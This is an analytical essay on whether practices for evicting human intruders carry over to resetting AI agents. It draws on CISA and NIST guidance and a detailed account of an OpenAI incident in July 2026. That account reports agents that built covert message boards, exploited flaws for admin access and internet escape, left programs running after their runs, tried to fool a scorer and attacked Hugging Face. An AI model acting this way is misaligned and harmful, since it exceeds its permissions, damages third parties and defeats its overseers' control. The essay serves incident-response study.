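# Where the comparison between evicting an intruder and resetting an AI agent fails

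## What evicting an intruder and resetting an agent each involve

Incident response is the branch of computer security that deals with what an organisation does after something goes wrong on its systems. One of its older problems is the intruder, a person or group inside a computer system without the owner's permission. Practitioners use "eviction" to mean getting an intruder out for good, which includes removing every means of return it has set up.

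An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, credentials and a task, so it can act on computer systems by editing files, starting programs or renting servers. When an agent misbehaves, gets stuck or finishes, its operator can reset it, which means ending that run and starting again from a chosen clean state. People who plan resets now borrow from the practice of evicting intruders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents with AI agents, explicitly builds on existing cybersecurity practice.

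### Removing an intruder

Suppose a company finds a malicious program on one of its laptops and deletes it. The intruder who put it there may still have access, because by then intruders often have other ways in. Each of these is a foothold. Footholds provide persistence, the general term for whatever lets an actor keep or regain access after an interruption.

The simplest foothold is an extra account. An intruder with administrator's rights can create a user with a dull name like "backup2", then log in with an ordinary password even after staff delete the malicious program. A stolen key is harder to notice. Programs identify themselves to one another with keys, which are long secret strings that work much like passwords, and an intruder can keep a copy of one on a computer in another country. The company can't delete that copy, so it has to revoke the key, which makes every copy useless.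 An intruder can also add a scheduled task, a command that the operating system runs at set times. If the task downloads the malicious program at three each morning, the program will return after staff delete it.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had to write a procedure for dealing with all of this at once after the SolarWinds compromise. An intruder had added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds, and used it to enter US government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private firms. The intruder then got past multi-factor authentication and moved into victims' Microsoft cloud systems by compromising the systems that let people use one login for many services. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. A month later CISA published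 *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein, a senior CISA official, said the aim was to make it less likely that the intruder "retains a foothold".

Evicting an intruder takes three phases, and the pre-eviction phase is mostly investigation. The agency works out which of its systems trust one another, since a login for one may also work on the others. It also traces the credentials on the SolarWinds server to the systems they reached. The investigation is slow, partly because an intruder with stolen credentials uses the network's own services and often looks like any other user. If the agency can't confirm that all the activity was benign, CISA tells it to assume that the intruder holds the most powerful administrative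 credentials on that server and may have held them for months. Fixing single machines or accounts will probably fail against such an intruder, and a full rebuild of the environment is often the safest course. Meanwhile, the agency tightens its firewalls and makes its plans over channels outside the compromised network so that the intruder can't read them.

The eviction phase has eleven steps. Staff begin by cutting the network off from the internet, and CISA warns that the procedure will keep it offline for three to five days. An agency that can identify every compromised machine and identity may disconnect only those. Staff then reset the password for the account that underlies the electronic tickets users and machines on a Windows network use to prove their identity. They do this twice because Windows still accepts the previous password after a single reset. They delete the malware they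 found earlier, check the software on network devices against known good copies, and cancel any login tokens they can't account for.

Staff then rebuild the compromised devices, wiping each one and reinstalling everything from a clean copy so that they don't have to find each thing the intruder changed. CISA's test is whether the intruder altered the machine; if the intruder only read data there, staff may be able to leave it alone. But when staff find an account's credentials on a compromised machine, they should also treat any system that account later accessed as compromised. After rebuilding, they take back control of the administrative accounts, change passwords and keys across the whole network, sever and repair the connection to the cloud, restart every server and workstation, and verify that each step happened.

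Under CISA's guidance, senior leaders at the affected agency decide in the post-eviction phase whether to reconnect to the internet. They first get a report on what staff have finished, what they haven't, and how much risk remains. Over the next 60 days, the agency tightens controls on its administrators' accounts. It also keeps watching, for weeks if necessary, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". CISA warns that agencies that do the job incompletely face "substantial risk for long-term undetected APT activity", where an APT (advanced persistent threat) is a skilled intruder who means to stay.

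CISA insists that agencies complete the steps in the order listed. It gives few reasons, though most are easy to reconstruct. If staff change the passwords while the intruder is still connected, the intruder may capture the new ones, or realize they have been discovered and create an account that nobody is looking for. If staff change the passwords before rebuilding the computers, someone may type a new password into a machine that still records keystrokes. Reconnecting before the final checks can let the intruder back in through any foothold that staff missed. Restarting network devices too early can interrupt the password reset while it is still spreading across the network.

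Few organisations evict a skilled intruder often enough to know all this by heart. Jermaine Roebuck, who oversees threat hunting at CISA, said in 2025 that organisations had struggled for years with "the right steps to take and the correct sequencing of actions". CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* announced a free tool to help with this in July of that year. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, built it under contract. The tool combines COUN7ER, a database of more than 100 countermeasures, each matched to something intruders do once inside, with Playbook-NG, a web application. A defender enters the techniques seen on the network into Playbook-NG, either from ATT&CK (MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods) or as a plain description, and gets a plan that the team can export and edit. CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips* also offers templates for common kinds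 of attack, such as ransomware.

CISA wrote the 2021 guidance for one intruder, whereas the tool produces a plan for whichever intruder is present. Attackers' use of AI hasn't made the tool's catalogue obsolete. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers with AI-driven tools work faster and against more targets, but use the same techniques as before.

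### Taking an agent apart

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow reporting program. The company gives the agent a copy of the code, permission to send changes to the shared code repository, and a key to its cloud account. The agent rewrites part of the program and proposes the change. To test it, the agent rents a server, creates a storage area for sample data, makes a second key so that the server can read the storage, and schedules the test to run every night. The next morning, the company decides to start over with a fresh agent.

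Resetting an agent normally leaves the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, unchanged. A company that rents its model from a developer never handles them anyway. The harness is the software and standing instructions that turn the model into an agent. The software repeatedly sends text to the model, reads the action it has chosen, carries out that action and returns the result. The standing instructions need separate treatment because they often sit in an ordinary file in the repository, where the company's programmers can edit them and often the agent can too.

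The context is the text an agent is working from in its current run: instructions, history and tool results. Saved memory is the notes the agent writes in one run and the harness loads in later ones. The credentials are the keys and permissions the company gave the agent. The footprint is everything the agent has created or changed outside its context, such as files, processes, accounts, keys, schedules and cloud resources. In this case, that means the rewritten code, the server, the storage area, the second key and the nightly schedule. Saved memory is also part of the footprint, since the agent wrote it, but it is listed separately because a later run will read it.

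Steinder and Franke (2026), two IBM researchers, divide an agent in nearly the same way in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. They describe it as an isolated place for a program to run, which holds a session with a model, credentials for tools, a buffer of context and a memory. They add that operating systems have long assumed that a program acts only on resources the system controls, and that agents break this assumption. An agent can send emails and delete records in other people's databases, and ending the program does not undo those actions.

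An instance is one run of an agent. Many instances can share the same weights; the company might run forty coding agents at once, all on the same model. A successor is the instance that starts after a reset to do the same or similar work.

Engineers have been separating these parts further. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the company first ran everything in a single container, a sealed-off computing environment in which an agent can run commands. When the container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic then separated the container from the harness, and both from the log of everything that had happened in the session. Now, when a container fails, the system builds a new one from a standard recipe, and a new harness can read the log and continue from the last event. The engineers also made credentials inaccessible from the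 container, so that an attacker who plants malicious text where the agent will read it can't obtain them just by getting the agent to look them up.

### Four depths of reset

Because the parts are separate, an operator can discard one and keep the rest, so "resetting the agent" can mean quite different things. Each column below covers one measure by itself.

| Part | (a) New conversation | (b) New container | (c) Credentials revoked, created resources removed | (d) Weights withdrawn |
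|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go |
| Harness | Stays | Stays, or returns from the same recipe | Stays | Stays |
| Instructions | Stay and load again | Stay if they are in the repository | Stay | Stay |
| Context | Goes | Depends on the service | Stays | Stays as stored text |
| Saved memory | Stays and loads again | Depends on where it is kept | Goes if staff count it as a created resource | Stays |
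| Credentials | Stay | Copies in the container go; the keys still work | Go | Stay |
| Footprint | Stays | Goes inside the container, stays elsewhere | Goes, as far as staff can find it | Stays |

Starting a new conversation clears an agent's context and little else. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context, into which the harness loads the project's instruction files and the start of the agent's own memory index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Memory files stay until a person or the agent edits or deletes them. The program also saves each conversation on the user's machine, where the user can reopen it. In the running example, the successor would start without yesterday's conversation in its context, but it would hold the same cloud key and could read any note the first instance had saved about the nightly test.

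What survives the move to a new container depends on the provider. The French company Mistral deletes the container of its web-based coding agent at the end of each session, and the user cannot resume that session. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* lists what remains: the session's history, for a time, and whatever the agent has already sent to the code-hosting service GitHub. Anthropic restores more. If a cloud session sits idle too long, the company reclaims the virtual machine, but a user who reopens the session gets a new machine with the old conversation restored. Commands that were still running do not come back, nor do the session's helper agents or schedules.

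A new machine starts from a fresh copy of the repository, as Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains, so instruction files committed to the repository return, but those on a user's own computer do not. The new machine also starts without Claude Code's memory notes, which are local to one machine.

Destroying a container destroys, at most, a copy of a credential. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* lists a GitHub access token among the things the container can use, while in Anthropic's hosted version the GitHub credentials never enter the machine. Either way, the credential keeps working until someone revokes it or it expires. Some schedules also outlast the container. Anthropic distinguishes schedules that belong to a session from those that run independently of any session. The coding agent's nightly test is scheduled in the company's cloud account, so it will run tonight whatever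 happens to the container.

The server, the storage area, the second key and the schedule therefore all outlast a new container. A leftover is any part of the footprint that outlasts a reset without anyone having decided to keep it, so these four are leftovers unless someone at the company chose to keep them. The proposed code change is not a leftover if the company has chosen to keep it for review. For agents, the word "persistence" needs a broader meaning that includes all of these, since something may survive an interruption by design, by accident, or because training reinforced the behaviour that produced it.

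Removing leftovers takes the measures in column (c). The company revokes the key it issued. It must also find and revoke the second key, which works independently of the first, and then shut down the server and delete the storage and the schedule. This cleanup misses anything that isn't on the company's list of what the agent made. A saved note with the server's address is easy to leave off because it looks like documentation.

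The model's developer is usually the one to withdraw the weights, by no longer offering the model to anyone. Instances at this company and at every other customer that depend on the model then stop at their next call to it. But the things the agent built don't need the model. The rented server still runs up charges, the nightly test still starts, and the second key still opens the storage. If the company connects its harness to a different model, that model will begin by reading the same instructions and saved notes.

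## The argument from eviction to reset, premise by premise

A company that evicts an intruder and a company that resets an agent have much the same problem. Each has to get an actor off its systems, and ending the actor's current session may not be enough, because the actor may have left a key or a scheduled task that still works. Security teams learned to handle this through serious failures, often because they thought they had finished when they hadn't. Operators of AI agents could learn it the same way, but it would be easier to use the guidance security teams have already written.

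The case for borrowing from eviction rests partly on shared mechanisms. A second key to a cloud account is the same kind of object whether an intruder or a coding agent made it, and staff revoke it with the same command. The operating system runs a scheduled task no matter who wrote it. The argument also doesn't assume that the agent is scheming. On the first day, a security team doesn't know whether the intruder has another way in, so it prepares for the possibility. An operator who doesn't know what an agent left behind could reasonably do the same.

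### What carries over

Some of the borrowing is sound, such as the advice to find out how far the problem extends before cleaning anything up. Security Magazine summarises a joint cybersecurity advisory on mistakes responders often make, two of which are relevant here. One is fixing the affected systems too early, which may alert the intruder, who then changes tactics. The other is rushing to reset a password, which may achieve little because the intruder probably holds several credentials.

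The point about several credentials applies to agents without any change. If the company in the running example revokes the key it issued and stops there, the key that the agent made for its server still works. The point about alerting the intruder applies less well. A defender can't freeze an intruder while the investigation goes on, but an operator can usually stop an instance at once, and a stopped instance can't notice anything. So it often makes sense to halt the agent first, investigate next, and delete things last. (Other instances may still be running, and so may programs the agent started, so halting one instance doesn't always buy as much time as it seems to.)

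The rule to replace credentials also carries over from eviction to reset. Someone at CISA copied administrators' credentials into a public code repository. According to HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, investigators found that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside CISA's own environments. CISA still replaced them, along with every other credential in every environment that person administered. The rule applies even when there is no intruder to evict, as in this case, because replacing a secret is usually easier than proving that nobody else has it.

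The same is true of checking the work afterwards. When staff confirm that a key no longer opens the storage, they are testing the storage service, and the result doesn't depend on who made the key or why.

### Four rules and their premises

Other eviction rules depend on what the intruder is like. Four of them are tempting to apply to resets, and each assumes something about the intruder that security teams rarely need to state because it is nearly always true.

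1. *Remove everything the actor made, because the actor had permission for none of it.* Once staff trace an account to an intruder, they don't debate whether to keep it. The hard part is working out who made what, and the answer also settles what to delete.

2. *Hunt for hidden means of return, because the actor planned to return.* Staff search in the places where someone who wanted to come back would put a foothold, and they treat a dull account name as a possible disguise. They also assume the worst when they can't tell, as CISA told agencies to do after the SolarWinds compromise.

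3. *Spend heavily on each case, because cases are rare.* An agency can accept several days offline and two months of extra work if it expects to do this once in many years.

4. *Resume once the actor is out and its way in is closed, because its aims left with it.* The intruder may still want to get in, but from outside. The people who go back to work on the network are the organisation's own staff, who never shared the intruder's aims.

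Even within security, the premise about rarity is shakier than the others. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that incidents were "relatively rare" when NIST published the previous edition of its guide in 2012, and that organisations usually recovered within a day or two. They say incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. But most incidents don't call for a full eviction. Evicting a skilled intruder is still unusual for any one organisation, and the most disruptive procedures exist for that event. A company that resets forty coding agents every evening can't take its network offline for three days each time.

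### When a difference matters

A long list of differences between an intruder and an agent proves very little, because an analogy can be useful even when the two things compared are mostly unlike. Philosophers of science have studied which differences weaken an analogy, because scientists often reason from analogies.

Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), divided the comparison between a gas and a box of billiard balls into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, such as the way both molecules and balls move and collide. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the balls' colours, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that physicists haven't yet found in molecules or ruled out. Hesse thought this part the most valuable because it suggests what to investigate next.

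One similarity between intruders and agents, part of the positive analogy, is that both work through accounts and keys that can outlast them. One difference, part of the negative analogy, is that the operator started the agent on purpose. Whether a particular agent meant to leave itself a way back belongs to the neutral analogy, the points not yet known to be similar or different, until evidence about that agent settles it.

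After sorting the features, we still need to work out which differences matter. Paul Bartha argued in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) that the similarity has to bear on the conclusion. On his account, a good argument from analogy meets two conditions. There must be a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. There must also be some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. However many features a gas and a box of billiard balls share, only those related to pressure could support a conclusion about pressure.

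A difference between an intruder and an AI agent stops a rule for eviction from applying to resets only if the rule depends on the feature that differs. To test this, one can write down why the rule works against intruders, then check whether each step of that explanation is also true of the agent.

The most obvious difference is that an agent isn't human, but this only matters for rules that depend on the intruder being human. It isn't a reason to drop the whole comparison, as people sometimes suggest. For example, staff should revoke a stolen key rather than try to delete every copy, because a cloud service gives access to anything that presents a valid key and copies can sit on machines that staff can't reach. Both reasons apply equally to an agent. The difference could invalidate another rule, though. Analysts sometimes guess where an intruder lives from the hours at which they are active,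 which wouldn't work for an agent that runs all night.

Someone who objects that agents aren't human may mean that agents don't make plans. That is a separate claim, and it needs its own evidence because, if true, it would undermine the rule about searching for hidden means of return.

Unlike an intruder, the coding agent in the running example had permission for some of what it made, which seriously weakens the argument. If an intruder had made the same things, staff would delete them all. But the company asked the agent for the code change and gave it a cloud account in which to test the code, and the server and the storage were sensible ways of doing that. Nobody asked for the second key, but nobody ruled it out either. Staff therefore can't decide whether to delete something just from knowing that the agent made it, and if they delete everything it made, they will lose the work they wanted.

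If a premise fails, the practice of eviction doesn't support the rule, but the rule may still be good for another reason. For example, if an agent does all its work in a container that is easy to replace, and has already sent out anything worth keeping, deleting the whole container is sensible even though the company authorised everything inside it. A rule can also rest on more than one premise, as the advice about investigating before acting does. So a failed premise is a reason to reconsider the rule, and sometimes to keep it in a different form.

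### What officials have borrowed and changed

US officials had begun to make adjustments like these by the autumn of 2026. SP 800-61r3, by Nelson and colleagues, is the third revision of NIST's standard guide to responding to computer security incidents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces the series to a 1991 publication. The third revision no longer sets out detailed procedures, because they change too quickly for one fixed document. It sorts the work into six broad functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

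Under the legal definition in that guide, an incident is something that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or a security policy. An employee who breaks the rules could therefore cause one, but all seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker.

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson listed three roles that AI might play in an incident: it could be the victim, deceive people on behalf of an attacker or a defender, or make either more effective. The list did not include an agent that causes trouble while working for neither side. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, drew a broader distinction between attacks on AI and harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. They counted reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, as a malfunction.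 They proposed updating existing response practices for attacks and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices in October 2026, three months after a serious incident at OpenAI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called them the federal government's most detailed security guidance for sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test AI models. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say some of the practices may also be useful to companies that deploy such agents.

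The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, which is the US administration's term for AI in general. It doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. NIST described its May workshop at the time as one on AI incidents, but by November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) described it as one on SI incidents.

NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly base their ten practices on SP 800-61r3 and the six-function framework behind it, and they cite that framework in many of the practices. Much of their advice to developers is familiar, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and keeping clean copies for recovery.

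The document's central definition, of an "SI control incident", is new. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take those actions. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, and so don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They add that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or to the information on it. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without anyone telling it to.

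NSA (2026), the press release, describes control incidents more loosely as significant actions outside the user's intent. The full definition is more useful for deciding what to clean up. An agent that rents a server nobody mentioned has acted without instructions, but it causes a control incident only if it also compromises one of the operator's limits. Those limits can be implicit, so people can easily disagree afterwards about whether the agent compromised one. Perhaps for this reason, the agencies tell operators to give agents written instructions that clearly state their scope and restrictions.

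They also change how an operator should look for ways an agent could return. Operators should map and restrict possible persistence mechanisms before anything goes wrong, especially any channel through which an agent could copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored. An eviction team has no reason to look for a copy of the intruder, because an intruder can leave a program behind but not a second intruder. Operators can follow this advice without deciding whether the agent plans to return, since closing a channel also guards against accidents.

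On cost, the agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations *frequently*, so these incidents would not be rare. They recommend agreeing in advance on responses to particular scenarios, building infrastructure to enforce those responses automatically, and scoring incidents by severity. An organisation that did this could save its most expensive efforts for the worst cases. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that cleaning up after an agent mostly means discarding a temporary machine.

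The agencies list separate practices for shutting down an agent and resuming its work. For shutdown, operators should build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity once they detect an incident or a near miss. This is very different from the older warning about acting too early, and is consistent with the operator's control of the agent's off switch. The agencies list collecting and keeping evidence just before shutdown, in the same stage of the response.

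Operators should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. After an eviction, the network resumes without the intruder, but with an AI agent, the actor itself resumes, or at least a successor that may run on the same weights. The agencies still call for checks before restarting, but they no longer assume that whatever caused the trouble has gone.

Stronger containment limits what a successor can do without changing what it is inclined to do. Some industry guidance does cover changes to the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI's) *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which also follows SP 800-61r3, includes steps for switching to a safe earlier version of a model, revoking leaked keys, retraining from a trusted baseline and testing the result before putting it back into service. The framework is largely about attacks on AI systems. Returning to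 the version from before the attack is a natural choice when an attacker has tampered with a model, but if the model picked up the behaviour in ordinary training, the previous version may well behave the same way.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and security lawyer, recommends the CoSAI framework in the opinion piece *Thought for the week* and remarks that not many organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents. NIST still lists updating SP 800-61 as future work.

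In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposes a more demanding condition for resuming, at least for frontier training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for what it does. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

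## A test case: OpenAI's clean-up of July 2026 and what came back

In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had taken control of a shared service on its research network. It rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its experiments. Within two days of the restart, new instances had found another way onto the internet and another way to pass messages to each other. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 19 July, OpenAI began a second, much more extensive clean-up.

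Most of what outsiders know about this comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the agents' messages and written reasoning on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

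### A message board that nobody set up

The shared service was Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in closed containers could install software without using the internet. Many agents used the same credentials, issued by OpenAI, to access it.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it had no way to reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files, failed, and left a file of its own in the store as a by-product. (It wasn't quite the first. In the timetable that closes its technical report, OpenAI lists a stray file from 20 April.)

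Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It worked out that agents elsewhere might have the file and might see a note in the store, so it wrote one: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents came across notes like this and added their own, creating a message board.

The agents built it with credentials that OpenAI had given them, in a place where OpenAI had sent them, for a purpose nobody had thought of. They didn't have to break into anything. So the first premise of eviction, that the actor had no permission for anything it made, was already doubtful in May.

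Later the agents did break in. On 26 May they exploited a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. On 26 June they exploited another to become administrators of the store, then created two administrator accounts and installed add-ons that could run commands. By July the store held both things they had made with valid credentials and things they had made with access gained through these exploits.

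People at OpenAI had seen parts of this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and saw that these agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

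### The first clean-up

The agents used the store so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. When responders looked into the outage the next day, they found an administrator account and several repositories that nobody had authorised, along with the add-ons. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also stopped giving the shared credential to new runs, blocked the flawed routes they knew about and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. A rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the administrator flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

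Much of this is what an eviction guide would recommend, and it was effective against the methods it targeted. Later on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed.

The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered, although the team in May and the responders in June had both come across it. OpenAI therefore made the familiar mistake of cleaning up too early, repairing the store before it knew what the agents mainly used it for.

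OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. Others ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which the company didn't intend to release and had trained for persistence and working with other agents.

### The return on 8 July

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt store. By 17:00 some of them were leaving messages for each other there. At about 23:00 an agent that would sign itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that most of the others came to use. It had discovered hours earlier that it could create folders in the store. Once it had concluded that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents could read the folders' names, and it used one to ask for help. (OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01, perhaps because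 it counts one of the folders that this agent made while testing.)

This method needed neither the credential that OpenAI had withdrawn nor anything left over from the first board. OpenAI told the investigators that the rebuild had wiped every message, and PHASEONE10841 had no information about the other board that had started that afternoon.

The model itself had survived the clean-up. OpenAI had trained its internal research model during the weeks when the first board was in use, and some of that training had rewarded such behaviour. The return on 8 July therefore bears most directly on the fourth premise, that the actor's aims leave with it. It doesn't show that the weights alone were responsible, because the new instances also had the same kind of impossible task and access to the same kind of store. A model with a different history might have come to use a message board too.

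Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, but a single agent was enough to set up a board that the others could find.

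The impossible tasks explain much of this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check, although OpenAI's version didn't include it and they could have passed by submitting their answers.

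The board also gave the agents a memory outside their own runs. Occasionally a container reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. Its posts on the board remained, and agents apparently began saving copies of their notes there for this reason. When PHASEONE10841 was running short of budget, it sent its notes to another instance that had the same task and far more budget left. That instance later directed hundreds of others, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

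Some agents even left programs working after their own runs had ended. These programs waited for the scorer to start, then reported to the board on how it operated. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this would help its peers and that it would never see the result itself. This persistence was deliberate, but the second premise of eviction concerns an actor that plans its own return, and these agents were planning for others.

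### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and soon they were running their own commands on those servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

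About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps or refused altogether. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

During the attack, the agents also used systems that OpenAI didn't run. They stored stolen credentials and other files in a user's account on another company's storage service. They ran commands inside a container that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and copied private data into public datasets on Hugging Face. Rebuilding OpenAI's own network would not have removed any of that.

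### When the runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a time when many would run out of budget together.

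Activity on the board then fell sharply, even before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Much of the trouble ended when the instances did, although nobody had changed the model, the task or the store. This is evidence against the view that a reset achieves little if it leaves the weights alone. But the investigators also attribute the drop to the attack's failure to turn up anything useful about the scorer, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

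The lull was also incomplete. On 13 July the agents still running stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens, the digital passes it accepts as proof of identity. With the key they could forge an administrator's pass. Sometime after that, another set of agents found the board, which nobody had removed, and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had invented.

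The agents' activity came back after two interruptions that were close to opposites. On 6 July OpenAI cleared the store and kept the model, and successors that had never seen the old board built a new one. On 12 July the instances ended but the store stayed as it was, so the next instances could use what their predecessors had left. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), is right that the activity came back twice, but it describes three agent societies in a row, each wiped out before the next one arose.

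### The return on 19 July

The clearest example came a week later, in a separate evaluation run with a different unreleased model. It was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next release, but had received different training in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Its agents searched parts of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Earlier runs had left the stolen signing key there in encrypted form, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging passes. The agents found all of these and made a new administrator's pass, which Artifactory accepted.

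They did this without an implant, a program that an intruder hides on a system to keep access. OpenAI points out that they didn't need one, because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they liked. Deleting every suspicious program and account would not have kept them out. Replacing the signing key would have blocked this method, but OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier agents left this material for others to find or just never cleaned it up. Either is plausible, since the agents shared credentials on purpose but also left a lot of material lying around. The answer matters for the second premise, about planned return, but it didn't affect whether the key worked.

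Other agents broke out of a container that day by exploiting a publicly known flaw. Agents gained full control of a cluster in OpenAI's research network and read 956 secrets from the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. A monitoring alert went off at 12:03 UTC, eleven days after the first return. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

### The second clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created. They disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had been using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. They also began preserving and then removing the files in the outside storage account. Among those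 files they found Hugging Face credentials, which led OpenAI to connect its incident with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

These steps were still an eviction, though more thorough than the first. But OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every workload that used its internal research model's family and had locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint from the family (a copy of the weights saved during training) still in light use, and shut that down too.

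| | What OpenAI did, 5–7 July | What OpenAI did from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | Rebuilt it and returned it to service | Blocked agents' access, then took it out of their environment |
| Message board | Erased it without meaning to | Disabled 311 repositories to close it |
| Access | Revoked the agents' credentials and withdrew the shared one from new runs | Removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts |
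| Network | Blocked known routes and restricted requests | Initially denied agents all outbound access |
| Task | Resumed it on 7 July | Blocked it |
| Model | Left it in use | Stopped it and its derivatives and locked down the weights |

The first clean-up repaired infrastructure, while the second also withdrew the model and the task, thereby treating the agents' conduct as part of what had gone wrong. OpenAI's view of the incident changed similarly. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running updates, OpenAI explains that it first saw the incident mainly as a security matter, but later came to see the break-in as the work of models that had turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

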